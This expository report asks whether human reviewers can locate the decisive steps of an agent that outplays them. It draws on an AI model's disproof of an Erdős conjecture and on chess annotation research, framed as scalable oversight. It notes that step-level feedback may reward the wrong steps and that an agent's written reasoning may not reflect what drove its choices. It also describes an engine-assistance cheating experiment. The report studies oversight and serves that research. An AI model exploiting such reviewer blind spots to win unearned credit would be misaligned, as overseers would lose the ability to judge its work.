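# Can human reviewers identify the decisive steps when an agent outplays them?

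## The question, and why chess can test it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a long series of steps, such as searching, writing, testing and trying a different approach. People supervise agents partly by reading the record afterwards and marking what went well or badly. That works as long as the reader knows the task about as well as the agent does. When the agent is better at the task, the reader may see that it succeeded but be unable to tell which steps made the difference. Chess players have faced a version of this problem since programs overtook the best humans around the turn of the century, and most of the usable evidence comes from them.

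In this report, a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and steps in one game or agent task. A reviewer is a person who reads a trajectory afterwards and marks or rates its steps. A step is decisive, roughly, if replacing it with a plausible alternative would have changed the expected result a great deal.

### A proof by an unexpected route

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points on a plane, can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. This is only slightly more than n, because C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement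 gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then worked through the proof and published a shorter version with their reflections in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In effect, they reviewed an agent's work after it had succeeded by a route no human had found.

One can read the points of the grid as numbers of the form a + bi, with a and b whole. The proof replaces these with numbers from richer systems called number fields. Each field has a degree, which is how many ordinary fractions it takes to write down one of its numbers (two for the grid). Others had done similar counting inside a single fixed field. Alon and colleagues name letting the degree grow without limit as a novel ingredient. In any fixed field, the number of ways to write a number as a sum of two squares, which is where the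 equal distances come from, grows more slowly than any power of that number. Along a suitable sequence of fields, it can grow exponentially with the degree. The infinite towers of fields that supply this sequence are the part of the proof that looks hardest, but they were already in the literature, so a reader who gave credit by apparent difficulty would have picked the wrong step.

Several of the same mathematicians point to a much earlier step that involved no algebra, the decision to look for a counterexample at all. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into trying to prove Erdős right. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood goes further and says the assembled experts would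 have found a counterexample if they had spent the same hours looking for one.

Both answers can be right, because how much a step matters depends partly on who would have to do without it. Gowers imagines the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. His first hint is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalize the best known construction. He lacks the background in algebraic number theory to give the third, so he asks a colleague, Will Sawin, who offers the growing degree, with a technical condition attached. A reader who already doubted Erdős would not need the first hint, and one who knew less number theory than Gowers would need many more.

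### Locating, judging and explaining

Reviewing a trajectory involves three jobs that people often conflate: locating the step that mattered, judging whether a step was good, and explaining why. A reviewer can succeed at one and fail at another, and the mathematicians' remarks include clear examples.

They could judge the proof with confidence. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. The group could also recognize when a sound step was not the best one. At one point the model's argument uses many prime numbers at once and balances their count against another quantity. After reading it, Sawin saw that a single prime would do, and the group calls the original "unnecessarily subtle".

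The mathematicians had more trouble explaining the model's choices. The model built its towers using the number 3, although 2 would have worked and made the notation slightly simpler. They can explain why this step works, but they write that the model's reason for choosing it is unclear. The only clue they found is one line in its reasoning about possible "nuisances" with the simpler choice.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) draw similar distinctions for chess in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, which sorts 84 groups of recent chess studies by the part of reasoning each one examined. They code evaluating alternatives, explaining a move, and reflecting on one's own errors and confidence as separate stages. They also separate whether an explanation is correct from whether it is faithful to the process that produced the move, and a plausible explanation may be neither. They found plenty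 of work on assessing positions and choosing moves, but much less on explanation and reflection. None of their nine stages is locating, which means going back over a finished game to find where it turned. This is one reason the evidence on this question has to come from studies designed to measure something else.

The nine mathematicians are close to a best case for human review. They are leading experts, they had time, and they were reading a proof, which a competent person can check line by line. They can check that the proof is correct, but there is no comparable procedure for checking that the growing degree, or the decision to attempt a disproof, was the step that deserved the credit.

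### Why anyone needs the answer

Feedback to an agent comes in two forms. Outcome feedback rates only the final result, such as whether the proof holds, the program runs, or the customer got the refund. Step-level feedback rates or corrects single steps of the trajectory. For the Erdős proof, outcome feedback would give one favorable mark to the whole proof, including the detour through many primes. Step-level feedback would praise the growing degree and mark the detour as needless. Step-level feedback is far more informative if the reviewer judges the steps correctly, but if the reviewer credits the forbidding machinery instead, it specifically reinforces the wrong steps.

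This makes the question part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Many of its methods break a big judgment into small ones, in the hope that a person can still make the small ones reliably. Whether people can reliably judge single steps taken by an agent that outplays them is an empirical question.

The question is also a practical one now. OpenAI writes that the model behind the Erdős proof was a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is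 accelerating its own work* that, by the company's own account, its agents produce more than three days of research output for every human working day. People cannot review that much output by redoing the work.

### Engines, evaluations and ratings

An engine is a chess program. The best known is Stockfish, which is free. Its developers state that it is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. An engine's evaluation is its estimate of the expected result from a position. Here evaluations run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and 0.5 means even chances. A move that takes a player from 0.5 to 0.1 has, by the engine's estimate, lost most of that player's expected result.

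Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, put a number on how well someone plays. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other, with a win worth 1 and a draw one half. By the official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should average 0.76 points per game, and one rated 400 points above should average 0.92. Past 735 points the table simply gives 1.0. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, has a formula that comes close:

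P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

P is the stronger player's expected score and D is the rating difference. The formula gives 0.76 and 0.91 for the same two gaps. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 10 for players who have reached 2400. A player with that factor loses 7.6 points after losing to someone rated 200 points lower.

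*Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) shows Magnus Carlsen at the top of the human list with 2840. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 in a variant with altered starting positions, and Stockfish 19 has since gained up to 44 points over version 18 in its developers' tests. The difference between 2840 and 3829 is not a reliable measure of the gap, because the engines earn their ratings against each other and FIDE does not rate games between humans and computers. But any gap of roughly that size is beyond the end of FIDE's table.

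A chess rating measures how well someone plays, but it doesn't directly measure how well they review a finished game, when they know the result and have no time limit. We also need evidence on whether skill at playing carries over to reviewing.

### What annotators write down

Long before chess engines existed, players published games with comments and developed a shorthand for marking single moves. People who mark games this way are called annotators, and they are the reviewers of chess. They mostly use six symbols.

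| Symbol | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| !! | outstanding move, usually hard to find |
| ! | good move, often a surprising one |
| !? | interesting or risky move, value unclear |
| ?! | dubious move, though not easy to refute |
| ? | mistake |
| ?? | blunder |

Chess annotation marks are a kind of step-level feedback on a six-point scale, but annotators use them for different purposes. Most give "!" for some mix of strength, surprise and difficulty, and rarely give it to an obvious recapture, even when every other move loses. The English grandmaster John Nunn, in his books on endgames, gave "!" to the only move that preserves the result, however trivial it was. His mark shows where the result depended on a single move, while the usual one is a judgment of the move's quality, mixed with some praise. Nunn could be that strict because the correct result can be established with certainty in the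 endings he covered, which nobody can do for whole games. The German grandmaster Robert Hübner stopped using exclamation marks altogether because he thought they showed only that the commentator was excited.

Sometimes all three jobs are easy. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, playing the program Deep Fritz, moved his queen and overlooked that the program could checkmate him on its next move. Any club player can find that step, mark it "??" and explain it. In the first game of the 1972 world championship, Bobby Fischer famously took a pawn with his bishop. Expert authors easily identified the move as worth marking but disagreed over whether the mark should be "?" or "?!".

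### How far chess resembles agent work

Chess suits the question for several reasons. A game score lists every move, so anyone can replay the game and see exactly the positions the players saw. The result is unambiguously a win, a draw or a loss. Ratings measure the skill gap between players, so researchers can test whether reviewers do worse as the gap widens. Most important, a much stronger engine can check the reviewer's judgment. If an annotator calls the 23rd move the turning point, a researcher can take that move back, try the alternatives and compare the engine's evaluations. The mathematicians had no comparable check for the Erdős proof. The engine's answer is still an estimate, since chess is far from solved, but it is much better than any estimate a human reviewer could make.

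Agent tasks are more open-ended than chess, where the rules are fixed and a typical position offers a few dozen legal moves. An agent with a computer can do almost anything next, and someone has to decide where one step ends and another begins before anyone can rate the steps. Most agent tasks also lack an opponent who tries to punish every mistake, as a chess opponent does. A bad step may therefore do no harm for a long time, or at all, and a reviewer has no refutation to look at.

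A chess score records every move, but an agent's record may leave out some of its actions, and the people who publish it may leave out more, so a reviewer may have no chance to credit a decisive step. OpenAI, for example, released an abridged version of the model's reasoning on the Erdős problem instead of the original output. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* calls it a "rewritten summary". However, chess scores contain none of the players' thinking, whereas agents often write out at least some of their reasoning. That could help a reviewer, or mislead one if the written reasoning is not what drove the choice.

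On balance, chess is probably the easier test. If strong players with a complete record and a clear result still misidentify the moves that decided a game, it would be surprising if reviewers of agents did better with less information. Success in chess would be weaker evidence about reviewing agents, because it may depend on those advantages, which agent work lacks.

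## What makes a step decisive

The rough definition of a decisive step, which is based on a change in the expected result, does not specify which alternatives count as plausible or who makes the remaining moves. The expected result depends on who is playing. Different choices lead to different measures, so which move mattered most in a game can depend on the measure used.

### Three measures

Let V(s, m) be the evaluation after a player makes move m in position s, seen from that player's side.

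drop = V(s, best move) − V(s, move played)

gap = V(s, best move) − V(s, second-best move)

uplift = R(s, strong move) − R(s, ordinary player's move)

A common way to judge a chess move is by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning. Lichess, a free chess site, converts this drop into an accuracy percentage for each move. Duolingo, which teaches chess as well as languages, uses the drop to separate mistakes from blunders, taking the learner's level into account.

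The evaluation gap, or gap for short, depends only on the position, not on the move the player chose. A large gap means that one move is much better than any other. When the gap is small, the player has at least one alternative that is nearly as good as the best move.

Uplift compares strong play with what an ordinary player would have done in the same position. R(s, m) is the average final result after move m under a continuation policy, which is an assumption about who finishes the game and how well they play. An ordinary player doesn't always choose the same move, so the second term averages over that player's likely moves. Timothy Gowers's imagined list of hints for the Erdős proof is an informal version of the same idea, since a hint is worth giving only if the reader would probably have missed the step.

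Units cause some trouble here. Engines traditionally report centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and several chess studies measure gaps that way. Lichess converts c centipawns into winning chances with a curve based on games between players rated 2300, which simplifies to

W = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

Losing 300 centipawns from a level position lowers a player's estimated win probability from 0.50 to 0.25. The same loss hardly matters to a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead, whose win probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.93.

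### Why no move raises the value

Suppose the evaluation is perfect, meaning that it gives the result that follows when both sides play as well as possible from here on. Playing as well as possible includes choosing the best move now, so the value of a position to the player whose turn it is equals the value after that move:

V(s) = the maximum of V(s, m) over all legal moves m

When the first player is to move, a position's value to that player is the maximum over the available moves. The best move therefore preserves the value, other moves preserve or lower it, and no move can raise it. When the opponent is to move, the value to the first player is the minimum over the opponent's options, so the opponent's moves can only preserve or raise it. Lichess tells its users that from an engine's standpoint "good moves don't exist".

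Adding up the changes over a whole game gives a simple account:

final result − starting value = opponent's drops − own drops

Most strong players believe that chess is a draw with best play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, each player starts at 0.5 and the winner ends at 1. A winner who never erred has no drops, so the gain of 0.5 came entirely from the loser's errors. Each of the winner's moves was at least as good as any alternative, but none was a winning move in the drop sense.

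In chess endings with few pieces, it is possible to check whether a move was decisive. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Every position has at least one move that isn't a blunder. Positions where exactly one move is a blunder, and positions where all moves but one are, were especially common in their millions of examples.

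Perfect evaluation also allows only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Chacoma and Billoni (2024) point out in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* that the gap can then take only three values as well. An engine gives evaluations such as 0.6 or 0.85 because it can't calculate to the end of the game. They argue that this limit makes its evaluations more useful than perfect ones for studying people, who can't calculate to the end either.

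An engine's evaluation sometimes jumps after a good move because, once the move is played, the engine searches further along that line and finds something it had missed. The position was already that good, and the earlier estimate was too low. The same thing happens to human reviewers, and it should happen more often the further the agent is ahead of them. A reviewer who feels that one move transformed the game may only have understood the position at that point.

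All of this assumes perfect play afterwards. If the value of a position is instead the average result that ordinary players get from it, it is an average over their moves rather than a maximum, so a better-than-average move raises it. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference between a move's value and that average the advantage of an action. Because this difference can be positive, uplift can give positive credit for a good move when the drop can't.

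### One game, three answers

Four steps from an imaginary game make the disagreement concrete. The agent stands slightly better, at 0.60.

- Step A is a quiet move. The best option keeps 0.60, the next best gives 0.59, and an ordinary player picks each of them half the time.
- At step B the best move keeps 0.60 but the second best leaves only 0.20. An ordinary player finds the best move 10% of the time and otherwise plays the second best.
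- Step C is the opponent's error, which lifts the agent from 0.60 to 0.85. The opponent had several adequate replies, and an ordinary player would have chosen one of them nine times in ten.
- Step D is an obvious recapture. It keeps 0.85, the next best move leaves 0.05, and an ordinary player finds it 98% of the time.

Assume for the moment that the evaluations correctly predict the results of whoever plays on. Then

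uplift at B = 0.60 − (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.36

uplift at D = 0.85 − (0.98 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.05) ≈ 0.016

| Step | Drop | Gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, quiet move | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B, move that is hard to find | 0 | 0.40 | **0.36** |
| C, opponent's error | **0.25** | 0 | 0.025 |
| D, obvious recapture | 0 | **0.80** | 0.016 |

The opponent's error at C has the largest drop and shows where the loser went wrong. The recapture at D has the largest gap. Any other move there would have lost a winning position, so D shows where the agent had no room for error. The difficult move at B has the largest uplift, and it is the only serious candidate if the purpose is to credit the agent for something it did well.

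It is also the easiest of the three to miss. A graph of the evaluation stays flat through B, because the agent only kept what it had, and then jumps at C. A reviewer who works from the graph will put the turning point at C, where the agent did nothing. In agent tasks, luck can also make the graph jump, such as when a search happens to return the right document first.

Duolingo built a feature that looks for moves like B. A neural network trained on human games estimates how likely a player is to choose each move. If the good moves together have a low probability and the player finds one, the software can label the move brilliant. One of the company's examples is Alexei Shirov's bishop move against Veselin Topalov. Shirov put the bishop where Topalov could take it without giving up material in return, and this was the only winning move.

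How much uplift a move has depends on who counts as ordinary. Anderson and colleagues fitted a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With n legal moves, of which b are blunders, the chance of going wrong is

b / (c × (n − b) + b)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for amateurs playing three-minute games online and c ≈ 100 for strong tournament players. In a position with 30 legal moves, only one of them sound, the formula gives an error rate of 66% for the amateurs and 22% for the tournament players, so finding the sound move has about three times as much uplift when measured against the amateurs. The model averages over obvious recaptures and very difficult moves, so it is a poor guide to any single position. In a few common endings, higher-rated players erred more often than lower-rated ones, so a rating alone isn't enough to determine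 what the ordinary player would have done.

### Tipping points

Unlike uplift, the gap can be computed without a model of human play, which is a big practical advantage. It is the difference between an engine's scores for its two best moves. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, used Stockfish to compute the gap and found that games alternate between quiet stretches, where it stays small, and volatile ones, where it swings widely. He calls the change from one to the other a tipping point.

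His main example is the second game of the 2023 world championship match. On his 13th move, Ding Liren could have captured a pawn, which was evaluated at +19 centipawns. The second-best move was evaluated at −58, a gap of 77, while a typical gap is around 10. Ding instead played a pawn advance evaluated at −65 and lost 16 moves later. On the Lichess curve, though, the 77-centipawn gap is a difference of only about 0.07 in win probability. That matters at a world championship, but it is small for something called a tipping point.

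A 1963 game between Pal Benko and Paul Keres shows the weakness of the measure more clearly, because a large gap doesn't always reflect good play. The first large gap in the game occurs at a recapture that no competent player would miss. A later one, of about 140 centipawns, does reflect good play, since Keres found a surprising knight move when exchanging queens was the natural alternative. In a book on chess method, the grandmaster Iossif Dorfman had identified the same phase of the game as critical.

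Barthelemy accounts for this by removing exchanges before he analyzes the gaps. In roughly 100 rapid and blitz games by top players and 100 games between engines, the remaining gaps follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.84. If the power law holds across the range, gaps of at least 100 centipawns are about a seventh as common as gaps of at least 10, so large gaps occur regularly. The distribution shows how often one move is much better than the rest, but not how often players miss that move, so his conclusion that tipping points largely determine the outcome doesn't follow from it.

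Chacoma and Billoni checked whether players miss the best move when the gap is large, and found that they mostly don't. In 3,000 elite games and 3,000 games between players rated below 1500, both groups found the best move more often as the gap grew. Past the first few moves, the winners of the elite games found it more than 90% of the time when the gap was above average. The paper illustrates a highly decisive position with a rook move that attacks king and queen at once, where the gap is about 700 centipawns. Club players learn to look for that pattern early on. So a large gap usually marks a necessary move that the player was going to make anyway, and it can't identify the exceptions, which are the more interesting cases.

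Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, tries to find critical moments from the arrangement of the pieces alone. He draws a network of which pieces attack and defend which. His fragility score adds up the importance of every piece under attack, where a piece is important if many of the shortest paths between other pieces run through it. Fragility usually peaks around move 16. In five of the nine famous games he examined, the peak came within three half-moves of a celebrated move. In the other four, it was at least eight half-moves away.

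Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, applied a related network measure of tension to 2,400 games by grandmasters and engines. The evaluations of won games diverged from those of drawn games before the tension peaked, so a reviewer who looked for the decisive step at the point of greatest tension would tend to look too late in the game. These measures are better at identifying complicated positions than decisive moves.

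### What a few strong moves are worth

Uplift is harder to measure, because it requires playing out both versions of the game many times. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) did this to study how much a cheating player gains from a few engine moves. White and Black were both Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. A helper, Stockfish at 3190, could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Each score is an average over a million games, with a standard error below 0.001.

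| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move, chosen by threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, chosen by the Bellman rule | 0.705 |
| One move, Bellman rule with partial hindsight | 0.743 |
| Two moves, chosen by threshold | 0.762 |
| Two moves, chosen by the Bellman rule | 0.822 |
| Three moves, chosen by threshold | 0.838 |
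| Four moves, chosen by threshold | 0.907 |

One strong move at a random moment did not raise White's score, and five strong moves at random moments raised it by 0.07. One strong move at a well-chosen moment raised it by 0.19, equivalent to about 140 extra rating points under the Elo formula.

In the threshold method, each time it is White's turn, the helper samples ten moves that the weak engine might play and ten of its own, and compares their average evaluations. It steps in if its own moves are better by at least a fixed threshold. When the helper could give one move, the best threshold was 0.205. When it could give three, the thresholds were 0.133, 0.147 and 0.193, so it should require a smaller advantage to give the first move than the last.

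Stockfish's raw evaluations were a poor guide for this purpose. Keren got substantially better results after converting each evaluation into the average score that 1500-rated engines reached from positions with that evaluation at that stage of the game. In effect, this changes the continuation policy, since the raw evaluations are based on far better play than either side would produce.

The Bellman rule, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, treats the choice as a stopping problem. The helper has one move to give and doesn't know what chances will come later. It steps in at position s if and only if

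U(s) ≥ V(wait) + θ

The uplift, U(s), is the helper's estimate of the final result if White makes the strong move now, minus its estimate if White makes the weak move instead. Both estimates assume that the two weak engines play the rest of the game. V(wait) is the largest uplift the helper expects to find later if it holds back now. A statistical model trained on 100,000 stored games predicts this value from the move number and how the evaluation has changed recently.

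θ is a safety margin that Keren tuned by trial, searching from −0.1 to 0.3. It can correct for errors in the estimates, and there is probably a systematic one. The model learns from the largest uplift that turned up later in each stored game, and a helper with no knowledge of the future won't always catch that moment.

Suppose the strong move would add 0.15 now, V(wait) is 0.20 because a better chance is likely later, and θ is zero. The helper therefore waits. Twenty moves later, few chances remain and V(wait) has fallen to 0.10, so the same gain of 0.15 is worth taking. A fixed threshold can't adapt in this way. The rule is also designed to improve the final result, whereas the threshold depends only on the immediate change in evaluation. The improvement from 0.656 to 0.705 combines both effects, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

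The timing of help matters much more than the quantity. The helper's moves are all about equally good, with a drop close to zero wherever it plays them, but how much a good move helps depends on the position. Often the weak engine would have found an adequate move anyway, or one side is already winning easily, or the two weak players will make so many later errors that a small advantage won't survive. A random intervention usually lands in a position like that. A few positions in a game offer a large uplift, and most of the value of help comes from those.

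A similar idea appeared earlier in research on teaching software agents. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes teachers who can give only a limited number of hints. The simplest plan is to give them all at the start. A better one, close to Keren's first method, is to save them for situations whose importance exceeds a threshold.

For the hindsight result, once the rule called for a move, Keren also played a second version of the game in which the helper waited for the next moment that met the condition. Keeping the better of the two final results raised the average from 0.705 to 0.743. Some of the gain may come from knowledge about timing, but picking the better of two finished games raises the average even when both moments were equally good. Similarly, a reviewer who knows how a game ended can easily credit the step that happened to precede a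 lucky finish.

Finding three good thresholds took more than a month on a 32-core server, so Keren built a simulator that draws evaluations from stored games instead of running an engine. The simulator's three thresholds scored 0.835 in real engine games, compared with 0.838 for those from the slow search. The simulator found the four-move setting in about eight hours. With three moves available, the helper used all three in only 44% of games.

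It is unclear how far this carries over to people. The weak engine errs because Stockfish adds randomness to its choices, while human mistakes follow different patterns. People are also worse at converting an advantage. From positions with a calibrated score of 0.75 at move 30, the weak engine went on to average 0.81, and human players of about the same rating averaged 0.64. Keren suggests subtracting roughly 0.08, which lowers 0.71 to 0.63. This correction is crude, but a single move would still be worth about 0.12.

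The bigger limitation for this report is that the helper chose the moments. It was far stronger than the players and could simulate what they would do with and without its move. The experiment is good evidence that a few steps can account for much of the value of strong play, and that a strong enough engine can find them in advance. It doesn't show whether a 1500-rated player reading the game afterwards could identify the same moves.

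### Who plays on

The example with steps A to D assumed that the evaluations predict the actual results. Drop that assumption at step B. Suppose that the difficult move really does keep 0.60, but only for someone who can follow it with several more difficult moves, and that ordinary players average 0.30 from there. After the second-best move they still average 0.20. The uplift is now

0.30 − (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09

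The move and the position are the same, but the uplift has fallen from 0.36 to 0.09, because different people are finishing the game.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess contest built around this effect. Each side paired a strong engine with a weak one called Maia, which imitates human players rated about 1100. Before each move, a coin toss decided which of the two would play, and they couldn't consult. One side's strong engine was Leela, among the best in the world. The other side's looked two half-moves ahead and averaged over who might be moving. That engine scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but 66.5% when both had weak partners.

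By a strong engine's evaluation, Leela gave up 1.16 percentage points of winning probability per move, less than the 1.37 its rival gave up. Leela was still losing the match because its weak partner gave up 4.21 points per move, while the rival's weak partner gave up 3.37. A reviewer who graded the two strong engines by the winning probability each gave up would therefore have preferred Leela, even though it was losing. Hamade and colleagues also cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who has said that with a weaker partner he often picks inferior moves that suit the partner better. The same issue arises when a person and an engine share the moves of one game, as in the simulated teams of *Modeling the Centaur* (2024).

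How decisive a move is also depends on the opponent, who is part of the continuation policy. Anderson and colleagues describe a choice between two moves that both lead to a theoretical draw, but one is much harder for the opponent to answer. The moves are equal under perfect evaluation, but against a fallible opponent, choosing the one that is easier to answer is a kind of mistake. In the sixth game of the 1960 world championship match, Mikhail Tal gave up a knight for an attack. Duolingo notes that modern engines recommend retreating the knight instead, but Mikhail Botvinnik couldn't cope with the complications and lost. Tal's sacrifice was an error as measured by the drop in evaluation, yet it was probably also the move that decided the game.

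One game is weak evidence, since Tal might have won anyway. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, tested the general point on 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates as level, within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search. Online players reached these positions 16.1 million times in October 2025. For each position, Park calculated what he calls the skew, the difference between White's average score and the score predicted from the players' ratings. If only the engine's evaluation mattered, the skews would be random noise.

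The skews recur across different groups of players and over time. Park randomly divided the players' accounts into two groups, kept only games between players in the same group, and compared each position only with others from the same family of openings. The skews in one group predicted those in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they carried over in full. Correcting for measurement noise brings the slope close to 1. Skews from October predicted those from June 2026 with a slope of 0.90, or 1.01 when he used only June games between accounts that were absent from the October data.

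Most of the skews are small, with a median of about 0.018, or roughly two points in a hundred games. In 71 positions the skew reached 0.05 in the same direction in both groups, which is equivalent to about 50 rating points, and in four it reached 0.10. Some of these are sharp gambits full of traps, but others are calm positions with no obvious tactics. Consistent with these results, the side with the worse practical chances in the strongly skewed positions took about two thirds longer over its move than the favored side.

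A player might choose between two moves that lead to such positions, one skewed 0.05 in the player's favor and the other 0.05 against. The engine scores the moves as nearly equal, so neither counts as a drop. But when people finish the game, the difference is 0.10, about half of what Keren's helper gained from its best single move.

That calculation treats the skew as a property of the position, which Park does not claim. Players choose their openings and may have studied them at home, and the faster replies on the favored side fit that explanation well. If preparation is the cause, a player who stumbles into the same position shouldn't expect the same benefit. Park plans an experiment that assigns positions at random, which could show whether the skew comes from preparation or from the position itself. Either way, the engine's evaluation of zero left out something that affected human results,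 even in positions where the engine was most confident.

So a claim that a step was decisive is incomplete unless it specifies who would take the remaining steps. For an agent's trajectory, the natural choice is usually the agent itself, because it took the steps that followed and would also have done so after a different choice. A step is then decisive only if the agent would have struggled to recover without it. Researchers can estimate this for a language agent by restarting it many times from the same point, as a later section describes. Human reviewers are more likely to imagine continuing the task themselves. They may mark a dozen steps as critical because a person would have been lost without them, even though the agent could have skipped most of them and still succeeded.

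## How chess annotators mark games, and what machines learned from their marks

Unlike players, annotators have no clock, can try out other moves, and know how the game ended. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012), in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, add that annotators may consult colleagues, books and computers, and conclude that their marks are usually of high quality. Most annotators are strong players, often grandmasters, so the skill gap between them and the players they review is small. These advantages should make them among the reviewers most likely to find the decisive steps in a trajectory.

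Annotators also decide which moves to discuss. Wirth and Fürnkranz found annotations in 86,767 games from a commercial database of more than five million. Those games contain 1.67 million annotated moves, about 19 per game. A 40-move game has 80 steps, counting both players, so annotators pass over most of them. Some of the 19 are probably moves in side variations that nobody played.

Annotators have unlimited time, but they study many games less than the players did. The chess historian Edward Winter, who has collected remarks about annotation for decades, quotes Imre König's rule that a conscientious annotator owes a game at least as much study as the players gave it. John Nunn wrote to Winter in 1985 that, when he was younger, he could scarcely recognize his own games in other people's notes. Once he began to annotate, he saw that this happened because it is very hard to work out what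 another player was thinking, and an annotator can always fall back on clichés.

For a humorous book in 1976, William Hartston annotated a composed joke game that starts with absurd queen moves and ends in stalemate. He used 24 clichéd notes, nearly all of which had appeared in chess magazines. One was that both players had undoubtedly foreseen the position. The notes fit the joke game about as well as any other, so they can't have contained much information about the games they came from.

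### Annotating by result

The result of a game is real evidence about the moves, but it is weak evidence about any single one. Suppose an annotator thinks a doubtful move is as likely to be sound as not. Suppose also that players win 60% of the time after a sound move and 40% after an unsound one, with no draws. After a win, the chance that the move was sound is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

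So a win should raise the annotator's estimate from 50% to 60%, which hardly justifies an exclamation mark. People tend to raise it by more. In chess notes, hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, makes the winner's moves look like parts of a plan and the loser's moves look like steps toward defeat. Winter calls this "annotating by result" and considers it one of the most formidable traps for a chess writer.

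His best-known example comes from a book by Pablo Morán about the world champion Alexander Alekhine. In 1944 Alekhine beat Gallego after pushing his queen's pawn two squares on move seven, written 7 d4. Morán gives the move an exclamation mark and explains that White is exploiting Black's unusual order of moves. Sixteen pages later the same position appears in a 1945 game in which Alekhine has Black against Medina. There Morán criticizes 7 d4 and recommends a different pawn move. The English edition of 1989 kept both verdicts.

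The result alone doesn't explain this contradiction, because Medina, playing White, did well to draw against the world champion. It seems more likely that the marks favored the book's hero. Macon Shibut makes a similar complaint about the games of Paul Morphy, the great American player of the 1850s. He writes that annotators wanted Morphy's wins to look like a matter of course, so they looked for typical errors by his opponents and left the combinations alone.

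A case from 1985 bears more directly on who can find the decisive step. In the second game of a match between Garry Kasparov and Robert Hübner, the grandmaster who gave up exclamation marks, Hübner retreated his queen on move 14. Raymond Keene, writing in *The Spectator*, called the retreat inexplicable and asked why Hübner hadn't advanced a pawn instead. The magazine *CHESS* criticized the same move, apparently on Keene's authority. Kasparov then published his own notes. He rejected the pawn advance because of a short sequence of captures, and called the retreat "an excellent positional idea". In his view, Hübner's fatal errors came on moves 27 and 30, which neither magazine had commented on.

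If Kasparov was right, the reviewers marked a good move as bad and left both decisive moves unmarked. He supports his case against the pawn advance with a concrete variation that readers can check. In Winter's account, the claim about moves 27 and 30 rests more on Kasparov's authority, and Kasparov also knew the result when he wrote. If *CHESS* did rely on Keene, the two magazines did not make their mistake independently.

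Sometimes a reader can catch annotation by result without an engine. Winter notes that in Reuben Fine's book on the 1972 world championship match, Boris Spassky supposedly makes a string of bad moves but still has a draw available many moves later. If the game began as a draw and is still a draw, either Bobby Fischer made errors that fully offset Spassky's, or the moves Fine condemned did no harm overall.

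Marks that follow the result of a game add almost no information beyond the result itself. An annotator who praises the winner's doubtful moves and criticizes the loser's is spreading outcome feedback over the individual moves. Someone who reads only the marks can't easily distinguish this from real step-level feedback.

Notes written before the result was known would avoid part of the problem. Some may exist, since Leonard Barden remembered Savielly Tartakower covering a sheet with variations during at least one tournament game around 1950. But later notes benefit from extra time for analysis as well as hindsight, and comparing them with notes made during play would mix the two effects. Controlled experiments on blame, which the next section covers, are a better way to separate them.

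### Checking classic notes with an engine

One way to test a famous set of annotations is to check it with a chess engine. Taylor Kingston, in *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, used Rybka 3 to check Alekhine's book on the New York tournament of 1924. About two thirds of the 110 games needed some comment, but Kingston included small improvements as well as blunders, and he found that Alekhine's judgment was sound much more often than not. He rates Alekhine's notes as about as accurate as those of several other great players, with only Mikhail Botvinnik and Fischer clearly better.

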